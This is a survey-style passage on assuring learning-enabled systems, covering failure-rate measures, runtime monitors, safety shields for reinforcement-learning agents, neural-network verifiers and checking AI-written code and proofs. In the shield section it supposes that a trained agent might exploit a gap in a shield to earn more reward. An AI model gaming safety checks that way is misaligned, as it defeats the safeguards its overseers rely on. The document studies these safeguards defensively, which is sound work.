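Track C2 included a paper that mostly gives up on excluding failures. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, measure safety by how often a network fails in actual use:

G = Σ Op(x) · [1 if N(x) ≠ f(x), otherwise 0]

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the right one. Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability that x occurs in use, so an error on a common input counts more than an error on a rare one. For classifiers, G equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, an established standard for safety-critical systems.

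The operational profile can affect the failure rate as much as the network does. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on one image in 10,000 by day and one in 200 at night. If a tenth of its images are taken at night, its failure rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.005, or about 0.06%. In a car where half the images are taken at night, the same detector fails on about 0.26% of them.

Bensalem and colleagues divide the failure rate into three parts. The estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture, and better training reduces it. The approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best classifier of any kind, and a better architecture reduces it. The Bayes error is what even the best classifier gets wrong, for example because people disagree about what an image shows, and only better data can reduce it. If a network fails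 5% of the time, the best network with its architecture 3% and the best classifier 1%, the three parts are 2, 2 and 1 percentage points. Strictly, the formula above gives each input a single right answer, which would make the Bayes error zero. The division helps engineers decide what to work on, but nobody can measure the parts directly without knowing the best possible network.

Testing can put a limit on the total, as in the earlier example of 3,000 tests without an error. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million tests without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise the limit by more than half.

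The limit applies only to the mix of inputs in the tests. If 300 of the 3,000 test images showed night scenes, the limit for night driving is 3/300, or 1%, ten times the overall limit. If none of the 3,000 showed fog, the tests place no limit on failures in fog.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot deliver the guarantee that a safety-critical system needs. Exact solvers handle only small networks, and they put the limit for bounding methods at about 10,000 hidden neurons. Researchers who test networks often try to activate as many neurons as possible, but this correlates only weakly with finding faults. Engineers can sometimes argue that conventional software is possibly perfect, but failures in neural networks are too easy to find for that argument to work. Their overall claim is a little too sweeping, because a proof of local robustness is a guarantee, though not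 about how often a car will fail on the road.

They propose first analysing and testing the whole system, partly in simulation, since some errors don't matter at that level. For example, a car may misclassify an object and still steer correctly. They would then analyse the AI component in detail. Statistical guarantees for the component would carry over to the system, in the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the error is at most ε".

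For the component, Bensalem and colleagues add a runtime monitor that checks every input while the network is working. Engineers record how the network represents known examples internally, group similar ones and draw a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new decision if it falls into a box of good decisions and rejects it if it falls into a box of bad ones. Rejecting every decision would make the network safe but useless, so the monitor also has to accept enough of them.

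The guarantee requires estimating how often the monitor's verdict is wrong within each box and how often new inputs fall inside the boxes. By the 3/n rule, bounding the error rate in a single box at 1% takes around 300 fresh examples without a mistake, so a monitor with a thousand boxes would need hundreds of thousands. Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematics for combining the two estimates to future work, so their paper describes a way to reach a provable guarantee but doesn't yet provide one.

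### Robustness across a whole category

A local robustness proof covers only inputs close to a given one, but a regulator would want to know how robust the whole network is. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) presents a tool that estimates this for one output category at a time. The score is the probability that a small random change to a random image from the category barely alters the network's confidence in that category.

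The tool draws sample images and discards those that the network gets wrong. Around each remaining image it tries many small random changes, records how much confidence the network gives to wrong answers, and fits a bell curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. It then averages the results over the category. It needs no access to the network's internals, so the network's size is much less of an obstacle than it is for a proof.

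Levy and colleagues tested a network with 797,788 parameters that sorted small images into ten categories with 93.7% accuracy. They used 100 images per category, and each category took less than 21 minutes. Airplanes scored highest at 99.91%, and cats and ships lowest at 99.52%. Levy and colleagues calculated that the probability of a score being off by more than five percentage points was less than 0.16% even in the worst case.

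Those five points are more than twelve times the gap between the best and worst categories, so the guarantee doesn't support the paper's conclusion that airplanes are significantly more robust. All the airplane images also showed the same type of aircraft, the Airbus A320-200, which the researchers chose because of their interest in aviation.

The error calculation depends on a strong assumption. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sample's average is far from the true average if every value lies in a known range. Levy and colleagues assumed that this range was five standard deviations either side of the mean, as estimated from the sample. If we assume only that each score lies between 0 and 1, the upper limit on the probability for 100 images is 2 × exp(−2 × 100 × 0.05²), or about 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

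Even if a score of 99.9% is accurate, one random change in a thousand noticeably shifts the network's confidence. That may be acceptable for sensor noise, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. Levy and colleagues say the result also depends on representative samples, which an expert usually has to provide.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 shows how far proofs have come. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

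| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft equipment | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

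The largest network, VGGNet16, was among the easiest to verify, so size alone doesn't determine how hard verification is. Some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. With so little variation, most ReLUs are certain to stay on or off, so the verifier has few cases to split.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The benchmark's creators used unusually small transformers, with two or three layers, and removed the easiest problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. That result calls for some caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this one contains almost no false properties that would expose a mistaken proof. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

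Making a network provably robust also reduces its accuracy. One network trained specifically for this classified 84% of small images correctly and was provably robust on 66%, for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network were only 57% and 35%.

Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model used in the experiments of *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026), has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet16 and around 900,000 times as many as the small transformers. The competition's closest benchmark to a chatbot involves medical questions and recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. In this benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network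 with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifiers prove properties of only the small network.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that formal verification so far works only for small networks, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Someone would still have to specify the allowed outputs, which is much harder when the output is conversation than when it is an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life.

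Statistical methods don't face the same size limit, and researchers are now adapting them to language models. The main difficulty is that the most serious failures are rare, so ordinary sampling may never produce one. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), earlier methods for estimating rare behaviour had no guarantee of accuracy, which the paper aims to provide.

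## Safeguards around learned agents and AI-written code

Verifiers can still only prove properties of fairly small networks, and statistical bounds hold only for conditions like those in the tests. Engineers can instead leave the learned component unproved and check what it does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for this in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They observe that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they think is the wrong way round. At AISoLA 2023, researchers applied this approach to agents that control machines and to language models that write programs.

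### How a shield works

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. Such an agent may do very well on average and still do something disastrous in a rare situation. Developers can penalise unsafe behaviour during training, but this only makes it less common. A shield is a component, computed from a model of the system, that stops the agent from taking actions that could lead to an unsafe state. Engineers build one as follows:

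1. They model the system by listing its states, the available actions and everything each action might lead to.
2. They compute the states from which the agent can stay safe. They start with every state that isn't already an accident, delete those in which no action is certain to avoid an accident or a deleted state, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
3. While the agent is running, the shield allows only actions that keep the system among the remaining states.

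Suppose a car is d metres from a wall. At each step it changes its speed v by −1, 0 or +1, but never below zero, and then moves v metres. The first round of deletions removes the state d = 0, v = 2, because even a braking car would move another metre and hit the wall. The second round removes d = 2, v = 3, because braking leads to the state just deleted and the other two actions hit the wall immediately.

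The states that survive every round are those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. The right-hand side is the braking distance, since a car that brakes as hard as it can moves v − 1 metres, then v − 2, and so on down to 1. At d = 6 and v = 3, the shield works out where each action would lead:

| Action | New speed | New distance | Braking distance | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 | 2 | 6 | blocks |
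| Hold | 3 | 3 | 3 | allows |
| Brake | 2 | 4 | 1 | allows |

The agent can choose between holding and braking, so it can still learn which earns more reward. If it holds, it has to brake at every later step, and it stops exactly at the wall.

### Shields for continuous systems

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a real system has infinitely many states. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) divide the possible values into a grid of cells and treat each cell as one state. An action is safe in a cell only if it is safe from every point in it. Working out exactly which cells an action can reach is very slow for simple systems and impossible in general for complicated ones. Brorholt and colleagues therefore pick evenly spaced points in each cell, simulate one time step from each, and record where the simulations end.

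Their main example is a bouncing ball. Ten times a second, an agent decides whether to hit the ball, which works only when the ball is at least four metres up. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at every bounce, and the agent has to keep it bouncing with as few hits as possible. The other four test cases were:

- a random walk that must cross a finishing line before a deadline
- a car that follows another as closely as possible without crashing
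- an industrial voltage converter that must keep its output within half a volt of 15 volts
- an industrial oil pump that must keep the volume in a tank between two limits

For the ball, the method computed a shield with 3.6 million cells in 19 minutes, using four sample points per dimension. JuliaReach, a tool guaranteed to include every reachable cell, took 41 hours to produce largely the same shield.

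Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields on an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent might behave too well to challenge them. The ball had no failures in a million runs. At 99% confidence, the 3/n limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure becomes about 4.6/n, or one run in 200,000 here. This matches the 99.9995% safety they report for the car, the converter and the pump. They report 99.9999% for the ball, but that would take several million runs without a failure.

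Sampling removes the hard guarantee, because every sample point in a cell may be safe while another point in it is not. This happened on a coarser grid with two points per dimension, where the shield let the ball stop bouncing. For the converter, two points per dimension on the coarsest grid produced a shield that passed every test, but with three points the calculation showed that no safe strategy existed at that resolution. The extra points revealed movements between cells that the first calculation had missed, so the first shield had passed its tests despite a faulty calculation.

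A random agent may not be the hardest test either. Training steers an agent toward actions that earn more reward, and exploiting a gap in the shield might earn more. Brorholt and colleagues also evaluated trained agents, but on only 1,000 runs after each training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways a shield can work. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose freely and replace unsafe choices. Developers can use a shield during training or add it afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues found that agents did better when they trained with the shield. In the car-following task their costs were 39% lower, probably because an agent trained without a shield learns habits that the shield later has to interrupt. Penalties alone reduced accidents but did not reliably prevent them.

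### Cars that misperceive their surroundings

A shield also needs the system's current state as input. The simulations provide this exactly, but a car on the road must infer it from cameras and other sensors, using learned classifiers that make mistakes. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein (2024) look at the condition that a car checks before a risky manoeuvre, such as entering the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. They show that this condition, which combines many small observations, can be more reliable than any one of them.

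In their example, the car checks 15 cells of road ahead for flat obstacles, and any obstacle that matters covers exactly six cells. The classifier for each cell detects a real obstacle 85% of the time and reports a non-existent one 20% of the time. If classifiers never erred, it would make no difference whether the car required one cell to report an obstacle or six. With these error rates it makes a large difference:

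| Cells that must report an obstacle | False alarms on an empty road | Single real obstacles detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Fränzle and Hein wanted software to make this choice. Society would set the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and an optimiser would search the equivalent conditions for the one that detects the most real obstacles. The simplest version needs a table that doubles in size with each added cell, so it becomes impractical much beyond 20 cells. They proposed a shortcut that groups symmetrical cases, but were still implementing it and had no experimental results.

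The figures assume that the classifiers err independently. If a reflection caused all 15 cells to err at once, the false-alarm rate would be 20% whatever the threshold. Fränzle and Hein expect similar benefits when errors are related, but leave the analysis to future work. They count a missed obstacle as a loss of performance, not of safety, because the car doesn't carry out the manoeuvre. At the strictest setting, the car overlooks one obstacle in six, so it needs another way to avoid hitting the ones it misses.

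Even with perfect sensors, a shield can fail if its model or specification leaves something out. Suppose the car approaching the wall holds its speed at d = 6, as the shield allows, and then ice stops the brakes from working for one step. The car reaches the wall at a speed of 3 and crashes, because the model did not include ice. The specification has a gap too, since it forbids hitting the wall but not hitting a person standing in front of it.

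### Letting a language model write part of a program

People usually have time to examine code before it runs, which makes it easier in one respect to check than an agent's actions. But wrong code can look right. Ahrendt and Havelund wrote on AISoLA's *Tracks* page that language models produce the most probable output given their training data, and that there are "countless examples of coherent but erroneous results". Automation bias makes people likely to accept such results.

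Daniel Busch, Gerrit Nolte, Alexander Bainczyk and Bernhard Steffen responded by having the model write only a small part of a program and testing the finished program. Their paper in the on-site volume, *ChatGPT in the Loop*, uses a web game based on the old puzzle in which a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time. Busch, Bainczyk and Steffen summarise the method in a follow-up, *Towards LLM-based System Migration in Language-Driven Engineering*. The developer draws a diagram of the game's screens and how they connect, and an ordinary code generator turns the diagram into most of the program. The generator also writes a prompt for ChatGPT that lists which variables and functions exist and which are missing. The developer adds the rules in English, and ChatGPT writes only the game logic, such as the functions that decide whether the player has won or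 lost.

The check uses automata learning. Software clicks through the game, observes how it responds, and builds a diagram of its behaviour that a person can inspect or a model checker can analyse. In the follow-up, GPT-4 converted the code generators from JavaScript to TypeScript. To test the check, the researchers planted a bug that stopped the game from recognising a win, then compared the old and new games automatically. The resulting diagram showed exactly where they diverged. With only the goat left to move, the old game announced a win and the new one did not.

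This test used one planted bug in a small game, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how many real errors it would catch. Comparing the new version with the old one also can't reveal mistakes that both share. Busch's later dissertation, *Hybrid Code Generation* (2026), adds templates that limit what code the model can produce.

### Answers that come with evidence

Dirk Beyer of LMU Munich proposes accepting an AI's output only if an independent tool can confirm it. In *Safeguarding AI-Based Software Development and Verification using Witnesses*, Beyer (2024) builds on tools that verify ordinary programs. These tools used to answer only "true" or "false", but many now add a witness, information that helps a second tool, the validator, check the answer. The witness describes a path to the error if the program is faulty, or contains facts that help to prove the program correct. In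 the slides for *Certifying Software Verification*, Beyer (2025) traces the idea to a 2011 proposal for algorithms that "prove their work".

Beyer's example is a short program that reads up to 255 numbers, each between 0 and 255, and adds them up. One requirement is that the sum s never exceeds 65,025, which is 255 × 255. The witness supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program returns to the start of its loop. If i is the number of values read so far, the central part of the invariant is

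s ≤ 255 × i, with i ≤ 255.

This is true at the start, when s and i are both 0. Each round adds at most 255 to the left-hand side and exactly 255 to the right, so it stays true. Since i never exceeds 255, s never exceeds 65,025.

Finding a useful invariant takes creativity, but checking one is much more routine. An AI can therefore guess an invariant, and the validator will reject it if it doesn't hold. Beyer concludes that "there is no risk in using AI-generated invariants" if a validator checks them. He writes that the invariant also implies the program's other requirement, that the sum is at least as large as the last number read. But the invariant doesn't mention the last number, so the validator needs a further argument about the final round.

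The tools for this already exist. An international competition in software verification evaluated 17 validators in 2024, one of which checked only syntax. Beyer also wants AI-written code to be verified using assertions, which state what must be true at specific points in the program. People could write these assertions, or an AI could generate them along with the code.

### When the program and the test share a mistake

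An experiment by Bernhard Aichernig and Klaus Havelund shows what can go wrong if the AI generates both. In *AI-Assisted Programming with Test-based Refinement* (2024), they had ChatGPT develop a program in stages, from a very simple version to a more detailed one. Each version should refine the one before, meaning it adds detail without contradicting it. Formal methods researchers traditionally prove refinement, but Aichernig and Havelund tested for it, which takes less effort.

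The program controls traffic between a mainland and an island. In one development, the first version stores only n, the number of cars on the island. The second adds a one-lane bridge and stores three numbers: a, the cars on the bridge heading for the island; b, the cars on the island; and c, the cars on the bridge heading back. The versions correspond if n = a + b + c. The test software generates random states of the detailed version, translates each into a state of the simple version, makes the corresponding move in both and checks that they still match. For example, n should not change when a car drives from the bridge onto the island.

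ChatGPT wrote nearly all the code and the tests, but needed a lot of correction. This development took 17 prompts. A second, in an object-oriented style that spread each move over several parts of the program, took 80 prompts, 56 of them for the refinement test. The researchers used versions 3 and 4 of ChatGPT and warned that better models might soon make such results obsolete, so the counts are now mainly of historical interest.

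Early in the second development, ChatGPT wrote a program that removed a car from the island but never added it to the mainland. ChatGPT's English description of the test required only that the island have one car fewer, and its test code checked that the number on the mainland stayed the same. The program, the description and the test were consistent with one another, but all three were wrong. After Aichernig and Havelund had the test corrected, it failed immediately. They pasted the error message into ChatGPT without comment, and it repaired the program.

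They found the tests easier to read than the program, which supports their suggestion that people should concentrate on reviewing tests and specifications. Reviewers would still have to notice omissions, such as a missing car.

### From conjectures to machine-checked proofs

In the on-site volume, *What Can Large Language Models Do for Theorem Proving and Formal Methods?* (Johansson, 2024) surveyed systems that combine neural networks with symbolic software and described a case study in which GPT-4 suggested conjectures. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq are essentially programming languages in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check (*Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, 2022). They are well suited to use with neural networks because they accept only a correct proof, however many mistakes the model makes along the way.

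Language models at first made many mistakes in proofs. Lu, Delaware and Zhang (2024), in *Proof Automation with Large Language Models*, analysed 520 errors by GPT-3.5 and found that it often got the overall structure of a proof right but the details wrong. They wrote software to repair the details, and it proved at least 76% more theorems than earlier methods.

By late 2026 models could do far more than suggest conjectures. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is defined much like the determinant but without the minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute even for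 large matrices, but the proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in his post *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026).

### Whether the specification is right

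Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether it is the statement they meant. This is manageable for VP ≠ VNP, because mathematicians have worked with the same definitions for decades, but a software specification is often new, long and specific to one product.

People can also easily leave a requirement out of a specification. Suppose someone asks an AI for a verified sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

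A January 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code, *Formal methods and LLM generated mathematical proofs*, likens formal methods to writing two programs for the same task and calling one of them the specification. This understates the value of specifications like the one for sorting, which is much shorter than most sorting programs and covers every input. But the comparison explains the missing car, because ChatGPT had written both versions, and checking one against the other finds only the errors they don't share.

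That risk grows as developers use AI both to construct software and to analyse it. *AI Assisted Programming (AISoLA 2025 Track Introduction)* (Ahrendt, Aichernig and Havelund, 2026) describes both as emerging uses of language models.

One remedy is to involve the user earlier. Busch notes that natural language is often ambiguous, so a model may misread even a simple request. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues use tests to clarify what the user wants. These tests define part of the specification without requiring the user to write formal logic.

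Users may not notice an ambiguity until they see a program that exploits it. One original requirement for the bridge was that "the number of cars on bridge and island is limited". ChatGPT wrote a version that didn't limit the number of cars on the bridge. Aichernig and Havelund only then specified that cars already on their way to the island count towards the island's maximum.
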